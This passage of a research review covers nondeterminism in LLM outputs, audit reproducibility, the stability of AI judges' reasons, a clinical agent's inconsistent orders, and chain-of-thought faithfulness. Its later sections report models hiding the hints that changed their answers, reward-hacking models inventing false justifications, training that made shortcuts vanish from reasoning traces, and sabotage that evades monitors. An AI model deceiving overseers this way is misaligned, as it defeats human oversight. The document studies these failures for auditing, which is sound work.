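The existing modes also have gaps. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores bit by bit while varying how the server did the work. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores matched in every comparison under vLLM's mode, and also under SGLang's mode with one attention kernel. With another kernel, SGLang's scores from generating text token by token matched those from processing the same text all at once in only 3 of 384 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of validated models, both modes had mismatches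 in every kind of test. Different scores can still produce the same tokens, so these results don't show how often the text would change. Qin and colleagues' own engine passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, and they provide a machine-checked proof that it is deterministic under stated assumptions.

A mode that works perfectly on one machine may give different results on another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the results of batch-invariant BF16 kernels still depend on the type of GPU, and proposes kernels that give the same results across types. In tests of six models, Du and colleagues found that switching between the BF16 and FP16 number formats changed 49–100% of the texts, although repeated runs within either format were identical. An auditor trying to reproduce a logged text would therefore need to know the format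 as well as the model and prompt.

### When the output is a decision about a person

Such differences can also change decisions about people. Strict 32-bit arithmetic left all 204,204 decisions of Zhang and Chu's 4-billion-parameter model unchanged. TF32, a faster format on Nvidia GPUs, rounds numbers to about three significant digits before multiplying them. It changed 41 decisions on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and 39 on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU.

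The two GPUs changed different but overlapping sets of cases. Based on the overlap that Zhang and Chu report, about 22 cases changed on both GPUs and 36 on only one. All had scores close to the cut-off. Repeating the test on the same GPU changed the same cases again, so an auditor who reran a decision on one machine would get the same result each time, even if another machine would have reversed it.

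Faster formats were cheaper but changed more decisions. These are the results for the H100, with costs based on rental prices in October 2026:

| Arithmetic and software | Changed decisions | Cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit | 0 | $42.49 |
| TF32 | 41 | $9.81 |
| BF16 in the transformers library | 586 | $5.63 |
| BF16 in vLLM | 448 | $12.93 |
| 8-bit in vLLM | 3,654 | $12.40 |

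The costs also reflect differences in the software, so the table does not show what the number format alone saves.

The largest shift was in the employment task, where the share rose from 45% to 54% when a 24-billion-parameter model ran in an 8-bit format in vLLM. That is about 1,900 more people out of 20,000. In vLLM with BF16 the share was 46%, so most of the increase came with the move to 8 bits. An 8-bit format rounds the model's stored numbers as well as its calculations, so moving to 8 bits is a much bigger change than adding the same numbers in a different order.

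The 8-bit version also passed a fairness test that the 32-bit version failed. The test allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the selection rates of men and women. The gap was 5.7 points for the 32-bit version and 4.2 for the 8-bit version. But when Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version had a gap of 5.4 points and failed. They conclude that the audit result depended on the configuration, not that the 8-bit version was fairer.

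They also warn against concluding that ordinary changes in precision routinely reverse audits. Changing only the arithmetic altered none of 312 audit verdicts under the tests they had specified. When they weighted the census data to represent the population, one verdict changed because a gap moved from 0.04999 to just over the limit of 0.05. The reduced-precision deployments changed some verdicts, but none under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's. At the preset cut-offs, every pass-or-fail verdict that changed was close enough to the limit that a different sample of people could have changed it.

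That is reassuring about group statistics, but less so for an individual. If each version flagged the tenth of hospital stays it rated most likely to lead to readmission, the 8-bit version would replace 232 of the stays flagged by the reference version with 232 others. These figures show how sensitive such decisions can be, but they aren't evidence of harm, because the model was barely better than chance at this task and no hospital acted on its output. Many bedside risk scores avoid the problem because they add small whole numbers, which a computer can add exactly in any order.

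None of these decisions followed a reasoning trace. If a model writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before it decides, a near-tie between two options for any one token can change the reasoning that follows. Such a model would therefore probably change its decisions more often than 41 times in 204,204. The 1.2–2.5% of maths answers that changed with server load may be a better guide, but maths problems have one right answer, and borderline applications may not.

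### Recording the arithmetic in an audit

Zhang and Chu propose a reporting protocol for such audits. Before scoring anything, the auditor lists the set-ups the audit will cover, including the one the company uses, a strict 32-bit control and, if resources allow, a 64-bit reference. For each, the auditor records the software and its version, the processor and the precision settings. The auditor makes the list because a company could pick a format in which its system happened to pass.

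The auditor then scores the same cases at least twice in every set-up, counts the decisions that changed and reports the lowest and highest value of each statistic. In the mortgage task, for example, one measure of unequal error rates ranged from 0.0489 to 0.0680 across set-ups. With a limit of 0.05, the model would pass in at least one set-up and fail in at least one other. The auditor would have to report that the verdict depends on the set-up, then either audit the set-up in use or restrict which set-ups the company may run. Under the protocol, the auditor keeps this range separate from the uncertainty from testing a limited sample of people.

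Two runs may not be enough to reveal all the variation within a set-up. The 24-billion-parameter model made the same decisions in its first two BF16 runs in vLLM, but four of them changed in the third. Auditors also cannot currently verify the settings of a model that a provider hosts. Keeping complete records is difficult even for researchers who control their own machines. Zhang and Chu did not record the version of the kernel library in any run, so their records are incomplete by their own standard.

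## Repeated runs of an HR checker and a clinical agent

In Xin and colleagues' maths tests, server load changed the wording of solutions far more often than it changed the final answers, but the tests did not show how often the reasoning changed. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) tried to measure changes in reasoning for language models that check other models' writing. The checkers almost always repeated their verdict but often cited different evidence for it.

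### Checking the same text 90 times

Companies that generate text with one language model often use another to check whether the text follows the instructions. Shergadwala, who works for the HR software company Workday, tested such checkers on two applications that were set up for the study and are not Workday products. One turns feedback about an employee into a performance review, and the other turns a worker's history and goals into a "career vision statement".

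Gemini 3 Pro generated 80 profiles of fictional workers, and four other models each wrote a text for every profile, which made 320 texts. The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. Each of them then checked every text 90 times at a temperature of zero. For each of 15 yes-or-no questions, the checker wrote a short justification and an answer. Eight questions were objective, such as whether a review had at most 200 words, and seven were subjective, such as whether its tone was constructive.

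Shergadwala's first measure, verdict stability, is the percentage of runs that give the same answer to a question about the same text. It averaged more than 99% for both applications and both types of question. The second, reasoning stability, applies the same idea to the justifications, but software first has to decide which justifications count as the same:

1. It extracts the core of each justification. For counting questions this is a number, and for most questions about specific phrases it is the quoted words. For the rest, including all the subjective questions, it is the sentence without punctuation and common words.
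2. A small language model turns each extract into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. A clustering algorithm groups extracts whose embeddings are very close. The score is the share of runs that fall in the largest group.

If 45 of 90 runs cite a count of 155 words and the other 45 all cite different numbers, reasoning stability is 50%. The results depended heavily on the question:

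| Question | Type | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | Counting words | 19% |
| Is the vision statement within its word limit? | Counting words | 30% |
| Is the vision statement action-oriented? | Subjective | 35% |
| Is the review's tone constructive? | Subjective | 71% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | Subjective | 83% |
| Does the vision statement name at least two listed skills? | Finding items | 92% |
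| Does the review include at least two project examples? | Finding items | 96% |

### How to read the 19% and the 99%

Shergadwala set the clustering so strictly that the software treats "155" and "156" as different reasons. Under a 200-word limit, both amount to the same reason, that the text is short enough, and at least one of the counts is wrong. The 19% is therefore weak evidence that the checkers applied different grounds. But it does show that they could not count reliably. A text has only one word count, so if the most common figure appears in 19% of runs, at most about a fifth of the cited counts can be right. Anyone who read the log would usually find a false number in it, and for a text of 199 or 201 words, a similar miscount could reverse the verdict.

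The low subjective scores are less worrying, because justifications can differ between runs without conflicting. To show that a statement was action-oriented, a checker might cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next, and the same text can contain both words.

The score also falls as the number of runs grows. The 200-word question scored 33% with five runs and 19% with all 90. With five runs, the score cannot go below 20%, because the largest group always contains at least one of the five runs. This makes it hard to compare reasoning stability figures from studies with different numbers of runs.

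The 99% for verdicts has a weakness too, because a checker that answered yes to everything would score 100%. Statisticians often correct for this with kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance given the overall mix of answers. If 99.8% of answers are yes, two answers picked at random agree about 99.6% of the time, so an observed agreement of 99.8% gives a kappa of only 0.5. A question about the headline's opening verb had 99.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.52. Shergadwala treats the low kappa as a statistical artefact and prefers a different correction, which gives 0.996. The checkers rarely changed their answer, but Shergadwala notes that they may have been saying yes by default rather than assessing the texts. The study cannot rule this out because it did not compare the verdicts with correct answers.

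A bias towards yes can make a model's answers consistent. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* describes a test in which GPT-5 mini judged 719 business hypotheses as true or false, ten times each. Its answers were 86.8% consistent, but it correctly labelled only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported.

### Different measures, different figures

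Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, show that measured consistency depends heavily on the choice of measure. They asked six models 150 medical exam questions, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. In each run, the model wrote out its reasoning, listed three to five clinical concepts behind its answer, and chose an option. The chosen options were 73% to 96% consistent, depending on the model.

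Bolla and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.66 to 0.89 between runs when they compared embeddings of the written reasoning, but the lists of concepts had an overlap of only 0.03 to 0.14. Overlap is the number of concepts that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct concepts across the two, so two lists of five that share one concept score 1/9, or 0.11.

The true stability of the reasons probably lies between the overlap and embedding scores. Overlap is too low if one run lists "heart defect" and another lists "cardiac anomaly", unless someone merges the two names. Embedding scores err on the high side. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that embeddings can place contradictory claims close together. For example, "the income covers the repayments" and "the income does not cover the repayments" share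 a topic and nearly all their words. The paper instead uses a model trained to classify whether one claim implies another, which can tell a contradiction from a paraphrase.

Comparing exact text is cruder still, but it sets a firm upper limit on how often the stated reason changed. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) analyses a test in which four models approved or declined 50 cases, three times each at a temperature of zero. For the two Llama models, the decision varied in 2 of 100 combinations of model and case. In another 38, the decision stayed the same but the text of the reason changed. For the two open-weight OpenAI models, the decision varied in 2 combinations, and only the text changed in 22. Even a changed comma counts, so the text counts overstate how often the reason changed in substance. The text was identical in all three runs in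 the remaining 60 combinations for the Llama models and 76 for the OpenAI models, so the stated reason did not change in those.

Reasons can still vary more than factual answers when both are scored with the same measure. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 answer 44 questions about a published simulation study in eight separate runs. Answers about what the researchers had done had an average similarity of 0.75 between runs, compared with 0.55 for answers about why they had done it. The answer to a "what" question is usually in the text, but the model often has to construct the answer to a "why" question. This was a feasibility test on a single paper, and Siebers and Frantz caution that low similarity need not mean disagreement.

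### A clinical agent that changes its orders

A medical order is easier to compare than a paragraph of reasons, because it has a destination, a code and sometimes a dose. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents, which are language models that act through other software, would place the same orders when given the same task again.

Bellibatlu and colleagues used MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in which an agent looks up patients in an electronic record system, sends orders to it, and declares when it has finished. The 50 tasks came from five families. In one the agent has to record a measurement, and in another it has to make a referral. In the other three it has to order magnesium, potassium or a repeat test, respectively, but only if the patient's earlier results call for it. They ran each task five times with each of two models, Qwen3-4B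 and Llama-3.1-8B, at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs. They chose models that a hospital could run on its own hardware, and compressed both to four bits.

They avoided a temperature of zero because it gave identical text every time on their machine, which handled one request at a time. When they added other traffic, the output of 4 of 12 zero-temperature set-ups began to vary, as the earlier work on batching would predict.

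The counts below cover only tasks in which at least one of the five runs placed an order, because a task with no orders can't show a change in orders.

| | Qwen 4B, 0.05 | Qwen 4B, 0.7 | Llama 8B, 0.05 | Llama 8B, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed in any way | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs placed no order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
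| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Orders differed, but the grade did not | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| Average pass rate, all 50 tasks | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

Llama at 0.7 had by far the worst results. All 43 tasks with an order had some difference among their five runs, but a task counts if even one run differs from the rest, and more runs would give more chances for that to happen. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also compared the runs in pairs. For Llama, 78% of pairs had different orders at 0.7 and 33% at 0.05. For Qwen, the figures were 29% and 8%.

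Some of the differences would matter a lot in a hospital. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for the upper (systolic) value. Another entered 118 under the code for the lower (diastolic) value, and a third entered 77 under that same code. In a magnesium task, one run ordered a gram of the drug, while another recorded an observation instead of ordering anything.

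In 26 tasks, Llama placed an order in some of its five runs but not in others. Ordering nothing is sometimes correct, but the patient's data were the same in every run, so at least one run in each of these tasks must have been wrong. The missing orders were easy to overlook because the agent declared itself finished in 61 of the 72 runs without an order in these tasks.

The address an agent uses can determine whether the record server accepts an order. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same referral to two addresses that the agents had used. The server created the order at one and rejected it at the other. During the benchmark, the agent would not have received the rejection, because MedAgentBench doesn't forward orders to the server and reports success for any order in a readable format.

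### Five identical grades

MedAgentBench grades each run only as a pass or a fail, so the grades don't show whether repeated failures have the same cause. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at 0.7, all five runs failed even though their orders differed. One run might have omitted the order, another sent it to the wrong address and a third entered the wrong value, and each fault needs a different repair.

In the HR study, the checker gave both the verdict and the reason for it. In the clinical study, the verdict is the benchmark's grade of what the agent did, and Bellibatlu and colleagues did not examine the agents' stated reasons. In both studies, though, a record of only the verdict would have hidden most of the variation.

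An obvious objection, largely accepted in the paper, is that these agents were simply bad at the job. Across all four set-ups, there were 38 tasks in which the orders differed between runs but the grade stayed the same. In 36 of them, every run failed. In the other two, all five runs passed, and the orders differed only in a label, such as "Orthopaedic surgical referral" in place of "Orthopedic surgery referral" beside the same code. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail inconsistently, but not whether capable agents also vary in what they order when they succeed. GPT-4.1 completed 91% of the tasks in a revised version of MedAgentBench that gives agents better tools for placing orders.

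The rates are also specific to these tasks. The increase in Qwen's differing orders at the higher temperature came entirely from referrals, where the number of tasks with differing orders rose from 3 of 10 to all 10. Compression does not seem to explain the problem. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Qwen at temperature 0.7, compressed to eight bits instead of four, the misaddressed orders disappeared, but the number of tasks with missing orders rose from 4 to 12.

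### Larger models and looser measures

Much larger models also vary when the task is open-ended. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight frontier models 100 customer-support records and asked for the main reasons for feedback, the main complaints and the main feature requests. They requested ten runs for each question and measured "theme churn" between pairs of runs:

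$$\text{churn} = 1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2}$$

$K_1$ and $K_2$ are the numbers of themes in the two answers, and $M$ is the number that match. If two answers list five themes each and three match, churn is 1 − 6/10, or 0.4. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest churn, 0.616, so fewer than two themes in five typically matched. GPT-5.6 Sol had a churn of 0.706, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, 0.877.

Bagal and colleagues matched themes by the embeddings of their names, so they also tested whether a strict threshold had inflated the result. In a fresh set of runs with Fable 5, churn was 0.55 at their usual threshold, 0.81 at the strictest and 0.36 at the loosest. The result depends on the threshold, but even the loosest left more than a third of the themes unmatched. Part of the reason is that a hundred complaints can be grouped in many sensible ways, so two different lists may both be good summaries.

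Fixing the categories in advance removed most of the variation in themes. Bagal and colleagues compared a plain Claude Opus 4.8 with an agent that used the same model but looked up stored themes, with each record already assigned to them. On 1,000 records, churn was 0.765 for the plain model and 0.104 for the agent, and whenever a theme appeared in two of the agent's runs, its count was the same in both. But the records that the agent cited as examples of a theme changed about as much as the plain model's, with scores of 0.461 and 0.448.

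Verdicts from large models are often steadier than this, but not always. In Chen, Chen and Li (2026), *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, eight models judged whether replies on a Reddit debating forum would change the original poster's mind. Over three runs at a temperature of 0.1, seven of the eight were fairly consistent, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.90. GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict all three times on 89.8% of replies. The eighth, MiniMax-M2.5, did so on only 58.5%. Each verdict came with a written justification, but the stability test covered only the verdicts.

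A model's verdict can vary more between runs when it depends on an earlier step. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs on 93.6% of 203 logic problems when it answered them directly. When a first call translated each problem into formal logic and a second call tried to prove the result, the figure fell to 71.9%. The translations often differed between runs, for example by turning "all" into "some", which changed what the second call could prove.

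Borderline cases are another source of instability. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) describes tests in which Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 43 home videos of children. The model's labels changed between runs for 16% to 37% of the videos, depending on the set-up.

The best evidence that reasons can also be stable comes from *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026). Twice a day for 30 days, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of 40 US presidential actions from −5 to +5 and to give a short reason for each score. Two runs on the same day disagreed about whether an action was good or bad in less than 1% of cases for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral's and almost 4% for Gemini Flash. The reasons were consistent between runs and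 between chatbots.

This is a counterexample to the idea that reasons always vary much more than verdicts, but the test of the reasons was fairly lenient. It used search-engine measures to check how well a comment on an action could be matched with other comments on the same action. Two comments on a health-care law may match because both mention insurance, even if one stresses coverage and the other cost. The 100-character limit also left the chatbots little room to give different reasons.

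### Repeating a wrong answer

A model can repeat its answer and its evidence and still be wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics, asked them to select genes by stated rules, and ran each prompt ten times. One prompt asked for every gene whose value in one column was at most 0.05, a task a spreadsheet filter could do. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 returned the correct list, but Claude returned a list that had no genes in common with it.

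Another prompt asked for the top 20 genes among those close to the threshold. Each of the three models repeated its own list in all ten runs, so a test of repeatability alone would have given each a perfect score. On a scale from 0 (no genes in common with the correct list) to 1 (identical to it), Gemini scored 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.14 and Claude scored 0. In a separate ranking task, Claude's answers included 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

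Rerunning a single prompt also can't show how much the answer depends on the prompt's wording. Riasat compared two versions of a ranking request, one stressing statistical significance and the other effect size. Gemini's two lists had an overlap of only 0.08, though the change in emphasis may justify some of that difference.

Chen and colleagues' persuasion test shows the same gap between consistency and accuracy. According to the posters, half of the replies had changed their minds. The models were wrong on 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Of the eight models, GPT-4o-mini was the most consistent between runs, but its answers matched the posters' least often. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since the models had no information about the posters beyond what the posters had written.

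When repeated runs give the same verdict, an auditor can't infer that they gave the same grounds, and the verdict could be wrong even if both match. Checking the grounds means comparing the evidence cited in each run, using a measure that distinguishes a paraphrase from a contradiction. Finding out whether that evidence actually produced the verdict requires experiments. Checking correctness requires an answer from another source. Ordinary code can supply one for word counts and gene tables, and Shergadwala recommends using code for every such check and keeping language models for matters like tone. But code can't determine whether a review is constructive, so the auditor would need human judgements for comparison, and people may disagree too.

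## Hint experiments: reasoning traces that leave out what changed the answer

Researchers can test whether the evidence a model cites produced its verdict only if they know the real cause, and the easiest way to know it is to introduce one themselves. In a hint experiment, they ask a question twice, once without a hint and once with one that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced the answer. They then check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint.

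In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters a question about Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem. The model correctly chose the answer about pilgrimages. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured "The reconstruction of trade routes", the model chose that instead. If its trace had discussed only medieval commerce, a reader would have seen no sign of the professor's influence.

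### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 by adding misleading cues to prompts for hard reasoning tasks (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others included worked examples in which the answer's position followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

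Developers later trained models to reason at length before answering, and Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

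Anthropic then rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers the hints pointed to. The models often made up arguments for the wrong answer instead of mentioning the hint, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. Young reports that fewer than 2% of traces mentioned the hint.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, the largest with 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint only moved the target answer to position A. The other five were in words, and they moved 10,276 answers to the target, about a third of the runs that contained them. Young then used two methods to decide whether each trace acknowledged the hint:

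| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, judge model | Acknowledged, keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question's metadata give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
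| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

As measured by the judge model, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size hardly predicted the rate. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) reports a smaller test in which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of changed answers, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

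These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that traces have improved. Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's 39%. Young's hints were blunter, the judge model used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated DeepSeek-R1 between the two tests.

### What the percentages measure

For the professor hint, the single judge counted 53.9% of the traces and the keyword method counted 97.3% of the same traces. The keyword method counts any trace with a phrase such as "the professor said", and passes only the remaining traces to three judge models. The single judge had to decide whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. A trace might mention the professor's opinion, include a plan to check it, and then give other grounds for the same answer. So the traces almost always mentioned the professor, but far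 less often gave the professor's opinion as a reason.

According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the steps a model writes even if no step mentions it. In the history example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write three sentences in favour of trade routes, and those sentences might then produce the answer. For some models, more than half of the traces that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. Researchers can look for this kind of influence by copying the reasoning from a hinted run into the prompt without the hint. But even if the three sentences did produce the answer, an auditor who read them would not learn about the professor's opinion.

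Chance can inflate the number of changed answers, because Young ran each version of a question only once. The models ran at a temperature of zero, but through an online service, where an answer can change between runs without any hint. If 6% of plain repeats changed the answer, and a third of those changes landed on the target, chance would account for 2% of hinted runs. That matters little for the professor hint, which changed 34% of answers, but the earlier-conversation hint changed only 11%. Nearly a fifth of those changes would be due to chance, leaving the model no influence to acknowledge, and removing them would raise the hint's acknowledgment rate from 35.5% to about 43%. Running each version many times would show how often answers change by chance.

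How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Planted hints are also cruder than most influences on a real decision. A postcode on a loan application doesn't indicate which answer is correct, and a model may treat it as one ordinary fact among many. An auditor therefore can't assume that a rate from these tests holds for a bank's system. The tests do establish that a fluent trace can omit something that changed the answer, and that this happens often enough that auditors need to check for it.

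### Valid steps and faithful steps

A trace can also fail as a record because its steps are wrong, even if the answer is right. A trace is valid if its steps correctly derive the answer from the question, but a valid trace isn't necessarily faithful. For example, a trace could correctly calculate that a loan applicant's income is too low, yet be unfaithful because the model actually refused the loan based on the applicant's postcode.

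Validity is the easier of the two to test, since a program can compare each step with the question. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) did this with artificial arithmetic problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. In one example, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs each marsh contains. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23.

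The marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 glands and 18 ilea. That makes 39 organs per manatee, or 16 modulo 23. Multiplying 16 by 21 manatees gives 336, or 14 modulo 23, which is the answer. If the trace adds the 18 ilea to the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, the answer is still 14 because both numbers are 21, but the trace has counted manatees as organs. The researchers' checker rejects that step because it compares the quantities used in each step with the ones that should be used.

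Puduppully and colleagues trained models only on valid traces, using problems of up to 15 operations, and then tested them on longer ones:

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers, of 4,096 | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

On problems with 23 operations, just over half of the 750 invalid traces contained only correct equations, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem. Arithmetic modulo 23 makes it more likely than usual that an invalid trace reaches the right answer by luck, because there are only 23 possible values and multiplying a wrong value by zero still gives zero.

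The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. In one version, they shuffled the tokens in roughly the first tenth of each trace's sentences. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 60% of the 23-operation problems. The model trained on clean traces solved 58%, and a model trained to write no trace solved 18%. So a trace can help a model reach the answer without being a correct derivation of it.

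The researchers trained these models from scratch with 124 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest current systems have, and they caution against applying the percentages to leading models. They also did not measure faithfulness, so a model that wrote an invalid trace in their tests may still have reached its answer through sound computation. The result does undermine a common shortcut in auditing, trusting the reasoning because the answer is right. That inference was safe on familiar problems but became steadily less reliable as the problems grew harder.

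### Summaries in place of traces

Many readers never see the trace. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to the user. They note that a summary may remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, which readers need to judge how tentative the reasoning was. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add claims that the trace doesn't support. They did not test summaries, so it is unknown how often this happens.

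In Young's data, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers that followed them. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong a word because a short answer omits most of the trace anyway. But a company that stored only the answers would have lost about two-thirds of the acknowledgements, and all of them for GPT-OSS-120B.

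Access to traces has narrowed. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, it used a smaller model to summarise only the longer traces, around 5% of them, and Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, concluded that users mostly saw the full trace. Customers of Claude Fable 5 never receive the raw trace. Official testers have faced limits too. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. AISI thought this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

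An auditor with only a summary of the reasoning trace cannot tell why a factor is missing from it. If the summary of a refusal does not mention the postcode, the trace may have left it out, the summarising model may have dropped it, or the postcode may have played no part in the refusal.

### How a penalty can remove the evidence

During training, a model may learn to get its reward through a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model repairing a program might write code that only returns the results the visible tests check for. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well.

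*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The accident affected a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features of the solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

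Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts. At the start, 89 appeared in the traces and 11 did not. By the end there were 126, of which about 80 appeared and 46 did not. Shortcuts would have increased by about a quarter, and those missing from the traces would have roughly quadrupled. Yet an auditor would have seen a 10% drop when counting admitted shortcuts, or a 61% drop when counting suspicious words.

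In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the report by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its reasoning monitors or using their output as a training signal. Such a policy is evidently hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar accident that affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and counts it as at least the second at Anthropic.

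Penalising only a model's final output may also affect its reasoning. In the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles and penalised it for using certain words in its output. A reasoning trace without those words makes an output without them more likely, so training reinforces both, and the words can disappear from the trace too.

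Jia and colleagues tried to train models to reveal their shortcuts in their traces. They gave a small model arithmetic problems along with a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training rewards the model for using the guess, whether or not the trace shows that it did. In one of their methods, the answer tokens could not draw directly on the prompt during training, so information from the prompt had to pass through the trace. Methods of this kind made shortcuts more visible in the traces, both on the arithmetic problems and in a code-repair task.

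### When a model needs its written steps

The questions in hint experiments are easy enough that a model could choose an option without writing anything, so it can leave the hint out of its trace without affecting its answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this is no longer true when a task is too hard to do without written steps.

The argument depends on how a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, processes text. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a result from a late layer in further calculation, the model has to write a token and read it back in at the first layer. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which acts as the model's working memory. The model learned to write from human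 text, so by default people can understand what it writes.

Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most serious kinds of misconduct to need such chains. To sabotage a project undetected, a model would have to plan several moves ahead and allow for its overseers. If it can do this only in writing, at least some of the plan must appear in the trace. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues reported experimental support in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They found, according to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), that models have to reveal their reasoning when a task is hard enough to make the trace a necessary part of the computation.

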